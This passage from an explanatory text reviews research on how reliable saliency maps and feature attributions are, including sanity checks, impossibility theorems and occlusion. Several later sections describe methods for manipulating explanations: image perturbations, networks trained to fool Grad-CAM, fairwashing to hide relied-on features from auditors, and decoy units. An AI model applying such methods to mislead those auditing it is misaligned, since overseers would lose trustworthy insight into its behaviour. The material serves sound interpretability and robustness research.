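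Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that repeating this procedure gradually erases information about the starting point. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

For example, suppose every layer has two units, and that the first passes 70% of its share to the first unit below it and 30% to the second. The second unit passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with its whole share at the first unit, the other with its whole share at the second:

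| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The difference between the classes shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so after four layers they have almost the same map, although they began at different units. Negative matrix entries can prevent this because they allow contributions to cancel instead of always blending. The gradient's matrices contain such entries, and Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient does not converge in this way.

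The last layers, which determine the predicted class, lose their influence. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

The theorem describes an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly real networks converge. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On VGG and ResNet-50, most of the modified methods reached at least 0.99. Some versions of LRP converged less strongly, but their maps were noisier.

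Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also lost information about later layers in these tests. The theorem does not cover these two methods because their extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so it cannot be written as a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' analysis for this case.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but allows each to influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed one part of the method and it failed as predicted.

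### Attempts to defend the modified rules

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, accepted the criticism of guided backpropagation but argued that their own variant, RectGrad, avoids it. RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation by its backward signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. They pointed out that this product does not follow the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues had assumed, and they reported that RectGrad's maps changed with the class. However, a method that does not meet a theorem's assumptions can still produce the same result, and Sixt and colleagues found in tests that RectGrad, too, ignored later layers.

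In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the recovery theorem to RectGrad, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. Their version does not require the weights to follow a normal distribution, only to point equally often in every direction. They defend the modified rules by arguing that the maps show the information from the image that the network uses, and that people have wrongly read them as scores of each pixel's importance.

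Zheng and colleagues also dispute the explanation by Sixt and colleagues. If later layers had no influence, changing them should leave the map intact. But when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the later layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. Some changes to later layers therefore matter, but this may not refute the theorem, because Sixt and colleagues explicitly excluded matrices with zero columns or with columns at right angles to each other, and setting most of the weights to zero can produce such matrices.

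Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps into a network as inputs to show that the maps are useful. When the network's decision on the map was similar to its decision on the original image, its classification of the original was more likely to be correct. The maps evidently keep information that matters for recognition. But images with clear outlines may be easier both to classify and to recognise from their edges, which could explain the result even if the maps do not show what the network used.

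Under this reinterpretation, the maps lose their appeal as explanations, because a picture of the edges that pass through the convolutional layers does not show why the network chose "pomeranian" over "tennis ball". It may still help a researcher see what information remains available. Sixt and colleagues allow that the limitation may not matter in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the image contains no competing object.

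### When a saliency map highlights noise

The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but people often want to know where in the image the evidence for a class is. A linear example shows that these are different questions. Stefan Haufe and colleagues used it for brain recordings in 2014, and Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues later applied it to neural networks.

Suppose a classifier receives two inputs:

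x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The input x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best classifier is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and the output is 1.

The gradient of f is (1, −1), so the saliency map shows 1 for both inputs. Yet x₂ contains no signal, so the class cannot be predicted from x₂ alone better than chance. In a photograph of a dog, x₂ might be a patch of wall that indicates how bright the room is. A network could use the patch to correct the brightness of the dog's fur, and the saliency map would highlight the wall.

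The map correctly shows that the classifier depends on x₂, since replacing x₂ with 0 would change the output from 1 to 6. It would be wrong to conclude from this that x₂ contains evidence for the class. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet do no better here, because a linear model has no ReLU and both methods therefore reduce to the gradient.

To find the signal, one can instead calculate how each input varies together with the classifier's output. Sixt and colleagues give the formula that Kindermans and his co-authors used:

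a = Cov(x) w / (wᵀ Cov(x) w)

Here w is the list of weights, and Cov(x) is the table of covariances, which describes how the inputs vary together. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance v and is independent of it, then:

Cov(x) = [[1 + v, v], [v, v]], w = (1, −1)

Multiplying them gives (1, 0), and the denominator is 1, so a = (1, 0). This assigns everything to x₁, however strong the noise is. Unlike the gradient, the calculation requires data, because one cannot tell from the classifier's weights alone which input contains the signal.

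Kindermans and his co-authors built PatternNet on this formula, applying it at every layer of a deep network. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternNet's maps also converge towards a single direction. They acknowledge that this may even be desirable for recovering the signal in the data, but the resulting map is of little use for understanding how the later layers reach their decision.

Real networks can also be sensitive to pixels that contain no useful information. Kim and colleagues trained a network on images with random pixels in one corner, and its gradients there were not zero.

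### Changing the map without changing the probabilities

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret identified a different problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). Saliency maps usually start from a class score, but a classifier's predictions depend only on differences between the scores. Take any function g of the image and add it to every class score:

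S′_c(I) = S_c(I) + g(I)

The softmax then gives:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels out. All the probabilities remain the same for every image, but the gradient of each class score changes:

∇S′_c = ∇S_c + ∇g

Suppose "pomeranian" has a score of 2 and "tennis ball" a score of 0, and let g, the function added to both scores, be 50 times the value of one corner pixel. Adding g shifts both scores equally, so "pomeranian" keeps its probability of 88%, but its saliency map now has a bright spot in the corner. With a suitable g, the map could show almost any pattern.

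Standard classification training gives no reason to prefer one choice of g over another, because its error measure depends only on the probabilities. The argument shows that misleading maps are possible, but it does not show that training produces them in practice.

A researcher can avoid the problem by differentiating a quantity that does not depend on g. One option is the difference between two scores, such as S_pomeranian − S_tennis ball, which shows what favours one class over the other. Another is the logarithm of the probability:

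∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

This formula subtracts the probability-weighted average of all class-score gradients, so any shared ∇g cancels. But when the network is almost certain of class c, that average is nearly ∇S_c and the result is close to zero, which is another case of saturation.

The gradient of a class score often highlights the object, which is surprising if the gradient can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that gradients show recognisable structure when this model matches real images. If they are right, a map can look sensible because the network has captured what dogs look like, even if the map does not show how the network tells dogs from other classes.

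### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods that give each input a value. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** The values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline.
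- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the value of an input depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that estimates an input's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves near a given input, for example whether it would rise or fall if one feature increased. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer when one or the other is true, taking the worst case over all models that fit it. For any complete and linear method:

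specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing without using the attribution can already achieve equality. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Models with a single input x show why this happens. Each model below outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness its integrated gradients value at x = 1 is 1.

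| Model | Integrated gradients at x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 | Effect of increasing x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily | 1 | −2 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays level | 1 | 0 | No change |

Unlike the attribution, the gradient can distinguish these models. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are smaller than a threshold that depends on the model.

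The theorem matters in practice because people use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from SHAP values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. In general, a value of zero does not justify this conclusion.

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the method is meant for a different purpose, which is to divide up the total difference from the baseline (1 for all three models). The theorem shows that this division cannot be used to tell what would happen near the photograph, but it does not show that the division is wrong.

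The theorem covers the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that attributions may be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the actual effect of changing one feature at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method tested was about as good as guessing.

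The theorem therefore does not apply to the plain gradient, which is still unreliable in practice, at least for changes of this size. However, the image test changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, whereas people usually use saliency maps to learn about a whole region, such as the dog's face.

Image regions raise a further difficulty because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring the group as a whole.

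*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts all the features in order, not that their values add up to a total. Suppose two pixels are always equal. A network that uses only the first can make the same predictions as one that uses only the second, but a faithful ranking puts a different pixel first for each network. If training can produce either network, the ranking may change from one training run to the next. Averaging the rankings of many networks makes the result more stable, but the two pixels then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. A gradient can still be correct for the network that produced it.

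Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, in which researchers first state exactly what they want to know about the model, then change the input many times and measure the output.

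## Tests that change the network or the image and check the map

Researchers do not know in advance which pixels a network relies on, but they can predict how a good saliency map should respond to certain changes. The map should change if they destroy what the network has learned, and stay much the same if they alter the image or the weights without changing the network's output or the basis for it. Checking that the output is unchanged is easy, but checking the basis is much harder, and several disputes about these tests stem from that difficulty.

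### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on a network's weights. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down in 17 steps until all the weights were random. After each step they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

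They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- The Spearman rank correlation of absolute values puts the pixels of each map in order of importance, ignoring signs, and compares the two orders.
- The signed Spearman correlation does the same but places negative values below positive ones.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average, the spread and the shared variation of small patches.
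- The correlation of gradient histograms compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

On each measure, identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score about 0. As a check, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images with noise, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed, as expected from the proof by Nie and colleagues. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed. The maps from both methods stayed the same however much of the network was random.

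Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and then to the same network with random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have used such a map to tell whether the network had learned anything about bones.

### When the eye and the rank correlation disagree

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also remained high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

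Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and this explains the disagreement. Suppose an image has a black background pixel (0), a faint pixel (1) and a bright pixel (10):

| | Background | Faint | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 0 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
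| Gradient times input, random network | 0 | 0.6 | −3 |

If the signs are ignored, both maps rank the bright pixel first, the faint one second and the background last, so their rank correlation is 1. The correlation is −1 when the signs are kept, because one map's ranking is then the reverse of the other's. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying the same image by different random vectors. The image's structure dominated the products, especially for images such as digits, where most pixels are zero.

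Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on how people display it. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of its inventors, correctly replied that the method passes if the display keeps the signs. Many displays use absolute values instead, and a person looking at such a map could easily mistake a random network for a trained one.

### Maps that resemble edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape, but the edge detector draws the same outline.

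"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a tiny network to show where the edges in a saliency map can come from. The network applies one 3 by 3 filter to a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to units that are on. In an evenly coloured area, the units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient changes. This happens for almost any filter, including a random one.

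So even the plain gradient can outline objects when the network has learned nothing about them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and the SmoothGrad maps fit this idea. They change greatly when the weights are randomised, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that they then look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

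### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison because it has had no training. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised these labels and reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how a network recognises digits should look different for a network that cannot recognise them.

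The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected areas. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still assigned positive values to most of the digit. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed clearly recognisable. Someone who saw only one of these maps could have thought it came from a working classifier.

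### Whether the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that similar maps from a trained and a random network do not always indicate a bad method. An MNIST image is a digit on a black background, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network also responds to it. If both maps highlight the digit, both may be correct. ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

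Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one picture determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

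Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted either the digit or the shape, depending on which the network had learned to classify, and it highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Maps from a random network and from a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient also passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these example maps by eye, but the maps show that guided backpropagation can reflect some of what a network has learned. This is compatible with the mathematical criticism, because fine-tuning can make the convolutional layers respond less to baboons, and guided backpropagation shows which patterns pass through those layers. The experiment does not test whether the map for "espresso" differs from the map for another class in the same network.

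### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to integrated gradients maps. They computed the maps with and without the multiplication while randomising an Inception network from the top layer down. Without it, the SSIM between the original maps and those made after randomisation was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on.

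They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Here the maps changed as soon as they randomised the first layer, with or without the multiplication, and the typical similarity to the original was close to zero. This happened because BERT represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and people display maps of text by adding up the values for those numbers to give one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancel out, and the numbers have no visible outline that could survive the randomisation.

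The same method can therefore fail the test on photographs and pass it on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their results over only ten examples of each kind, so the exact similarities are uncertain, but the large difference between images and text is unlikely to be due to chance. They recommend comparing maps with and without multiplication by the input to see how much of the map comes from the input.

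### Flaws in randomising from the top

Other critics accepted the basic idea of the test but objected to using its scores to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by noting that guided backpropagation and LRP scored worse than the gradient when the weights were randomised, but better in tests that remove pixels. Several of them had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

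Their main objection is that noise scores well. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB measures how much the patches vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies on its own, and C is a small constant. If a method draws fresh random noise for every map, σ_AB and SSIM are both about zero, so the method gets an almost perfect score although it explains nothing. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this test.

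Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should not change completely while the lower layers are intact. They give three reasons:

- **Pixels that the lower layers ignore.** If these layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network use it. The lake should be dark on the map before and after the randomisation.
- **Strong activations.** Take two equally large groups of units, one with activations ten times as strong as the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total effect on a unit above, the weak group's effect exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The regions that excite the strong group will usually still matter most.
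- **Skip connections.** Some networks, such as ResNet, copy activations past a layer and add them to its output. Suppose 8 points of a class score of 10 come through the copy. Randomising the layer affects only the other 2, so most of the map should remain. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after such a change were strongly correlated.

These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly when part of the network is random, but not why the guided backpropagation map in the X-ray example still looked the same when every layer was random.

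*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the test. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise explains only part of the difference.

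The other version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Hedström and colleagues measure a map's complexity by sorting its values into bins and calculating the entropy, which is high if the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original result. But entropy does not depend on where the values are in the image, so it can also rise when a map keeps the bird's outline and gains faint noise in the background. The new ranking is therefore no more conclusive than the old one.

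The repaired tests are not very reliable either. In some settings a map of random values ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests on how consistently they react to small and large disturbances. The original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as a yes-or-no question. All the methods they tried pass by that standard, because their maps changed to some degree when the network was randomised. A map that clearly fails ignores the weights, so it cannot explain what the network learned. A pass shows only that the weights influence the map in some way.

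It is also easy to change a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes maps for all labels and lets them compete at each pixel, setting the pixel to zero unless the chosen label wins. With this step, both gradient times input and LRP passed. The paper argues that the step may also improve the maps, but passing the tests does not establish this. The paper also recommends subtler tests that disturb the network less.

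### Random networks and chance findings

The same comparison can expose false discoveries about units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance.

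For the neural-network version, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer's averages to principal components, the weighted combinations of units that vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the sentiment of the sentences. Some components of this untrained network did, at the usual 5% significance level.

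At that level, each meaningless component has a 5% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 of them, about 50 would pass:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

If the tests are independent, the number of successes will usually lie between 36 and 64. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to count as a success, though it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. A researcher who showed only the 50 successes could make the network appear to contain many sentiment detectors.

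The Bonferroni correction solves this problem by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each component then needs a correlation of about 0.23 to reach the 0.005% level, and the chance of even one false discovery among the 1,000 is at most 5%. *The Dead Salmons* leaves out the correction to show what happens without it.

A network with random weights still carries information about its input, so a sentence with "awful" produces different activations from one with "superb". In a large enough sample, this difference appears as a real correlation with sentiment that training did not produce and that correcting for chance will not remove.

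The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones of the same architecture. Suppose T is some measure of success, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none matches the trained network and 8/101 (about 0.08) if seven do.

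In this test, all layers of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Much of what looked like learned knowledge was already in the words, though BERT may still learn something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

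This baseline would also be useful for older findings, such as the LSTM cells that Karpathy and colleagues visualised by colouring text. The same text could be coloured by the cells of an untrained LSTM. Chance is unlikely to explain a cell that stays on through a 230-character quotation, which is a far closer match than a correlation of 0.11. It is a more plausible explanation for weaker patterns found by searching through hundreds of cells.

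### Changing the map but not the prediction

Researchers have also tested changes that should leave the map the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. They let each pixel value change by at most ε, typically 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference that is hard to see.

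The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues works much like activation maximisation. It computes how the map would change if each pixel changed, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that distorts the map most, and repeats this 300 times. The attack needs the derivative of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The altered images also distorted the original network's maps.

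They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Even after random changes of size 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000. Targeted attacks reduced the overlap much further. In one photograph of a truck, the attack moved the bright area of the map to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the image correctly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, though attacks on it could still succeed.

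The large number of pixels makes this possible. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. Consider a simple network S = g(w·x), with d inputs and weights of size 1/√d. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up:

w·δ = d · ε/√d = ε√d

With random signs, the total is typically only about ε. For AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, coordinated signs make it 388 times as large. In this simple network, the same change would also affect the class score most. In deeper networks, the two directions differ. On 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most damaged the map was nearly at right angles to the one that most damaged the prediction.

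They do not conclude that the saliency method is broken. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small edits both before and after the attack, which changes the network's local sensitivity but not its answer. This doesn't much help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, since two X-rays that look identical could lead the doctor to different places.

### The role of curvature

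Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. In one example, they made a barely visible change to a photograph that left the network's output almost the same but replaced the map with a written message saying that the map had been manipulated.

They traced this to the geometry of the network's function. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move the image along this surface without changing the score. Even a short move changes the gradient's direction if the surface is strongly curved, while the direction stays the same if the surface is flat.

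For example, let the score be the distance of a point (x₁, x₂) from the origin. The points with a score of r form a circle of radius r. The gradient is (1, 0) at (r, 0), where only x₁ matters, and (0, 1) at (0, r), where only x₂ matters. The arc between these two points is πr/2 long, which is 157 for a radius of 100 but 1.57 for a radius of 1, where the circle is much more curved.

Dombrowski and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far an attacker can change a map, and used it to make maps more robust. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp folds, where the gradient jumps. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off these folds, which reduces the curvature. However, a map computed with softplus describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the image.

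*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks on MNIST images altered to distort their maps. This made the gradient maps much more robust, and they also looked better for unaltered images.

### Networks built to mislead

An attacker who controls the network can manipulate its saliency maps without changing the image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) further trains an existing classifier with an added goal, such as making Grad-CAM highlight a chosen part of every image, while keeping the classifications accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument had shown that such networks can exist, and this paper produces them through ordinary training.

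A changed map with an unchanged prediction does not prove that the map is wrong, because the new training may also have changed how the network reaches its decisions. The paper therefore uses a test that removes pixels to check whether the network still relies on the same parts of the image.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains in theory why there is so much freedom. Real images make up only a small part of all possible combinations of pixels, and the predictions on real images do not determine how the network behaves elsewhere. Suppose pixels 2 and 3 are equal in every real image. These two functions then give the same output for all of them:

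f(x) = x₁
f′(x) = x₁ + 100(x₂ − x₃)

The gradient of f is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient of f′ is (1, 100, −100), so the map for f′ shows almost only pixels 2 and 3. This map correctly shows what would happen if someone edited one of these pixels alone, but real images never differ in that way. A company could use the same trick to hide from an auditor which features its network relies on.

Activation maximisation has a similar weakness. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes networks built so that the optimised image for a unit shows a pattern unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. The trick relies on the fact that optimised images look different from photographs, so a network can learn to tell them apart. A simple version of such a unit is:

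a = max(0, N − 100D) + max(0, V − 100(1 − D))

Here D is 0 for photographs and 1 for artificial images, N is the response to dog faces, and V is the response to a decoy pattern such as stripes. Both responses lie between 0 and 100. The second term is zero for a photograph, so the unit responds to dog faces, and the first term is zero for an artificial image, so the unit responds to stripes. Activation maximisation starts from noise, where D is 1, so it produces stripes. The top-activating photographs would still show dogs, which is a reason to look at both kinds of picture.

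Such a unit would have to be built deliberately, but the paper also reports a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks. These networks process optimised images very differently from photographs, even when both strongly activate the same unit. Researchers can measure this difference in the layers below the unit before they trust its optimised image.

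## Tests that remove pixels or plant a known answer

Randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the network at all, but not whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Researchers can test for that effect by removing pixels and running the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in their 2013 deconvnet paper.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised the objects themselves or relied on their surroundings. They slid a grey square over a photograph and ran the network again at each position, a procedure known as occlusion. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of one feature map in layer 5. They chose the map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They published three cases:

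| Photograph | Pattern that excited the strongest feature map | Region that mattered to the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a tennis ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Dog with people | Human faces | The dog |

In the first photograph, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball.

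From a picture of the strongest activation alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network recognised the car mainly by its text, but covering the wheel lowered the class probability more than covering the text did. Zeiler and Fergus explained the third case by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps, and the same explanation fits the car.

Occlusion gives causal evidence about regions of the image, but not about a single feature map, because covering the text affects every unit that responds to that part of the photograph, not just those in the text feature map. Three photographs are also too few to show how often the strongest feature map and the most influential region differ.

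### Covering the same part of different dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used masking to test whether the network represents the same body part in a consistent way. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, such as the left eye. For each dog, they calculated how the activations of a layer changed:

ε = x − x̃

Let x be the list of activations for the original photograph of a dog and x̃ the list for the masked one. The test computes the change x − x̃ for each dog, then compares the signs of the changes between every pair of dogs. If four units change by (2, −1, −3, 1) in one dog and by (1, −2, −1, −1) in another, only the fourth unit differs in sign, so the pair's score is 0.25. A lower score means that masking has a more consistent effect across dogs.

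| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random region | 0.107 | 0.073 |

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that layer 5 matches the same parts of different dogs to some degree. The difference almost disappears in layer 7, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

Position may explain part of the result in layer 5. Units there still correspond to particular places in the image, and the left eye is in roughly the same place in five frontal portraits. The random regions may have been in a different place each time, which would make their effects less consistent even if the network did not represent eyes.

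### The cost of occlusion

A saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion takes a forward pass for every position of the square. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion with a 64 by 64 pixel square, moving it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 forward passes. Moving the square one pixel at a time would take 25,921 passes.

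Covering one region at a time also misses evidence that the network has in duplicate, as in the saturation example where either the dog's face or its tail is enough for the full score. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, avoids this by hiding many regions at once. It divides the image into a coarse grid, hides each cell with a probability of one half, and smooths the edges of the resulting mask. The importance of a pixel p is the average class score over all masks that leave it visible:

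S(p) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1]

Here f is the class score, I is the image, M is the random mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the saturation example, the face and the tail both stand out because each has an average of 1, while an irrelevant patch of background has an average of only 0.75, since a quarter of the masks hide both parts of the dog. The method needs even more computation, as Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for a VGG network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

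### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also developed two scores for judging any saliency map. Unlike scores based on hand-drawn boxes, they do not penalise an accurate map when the network relies on the background.

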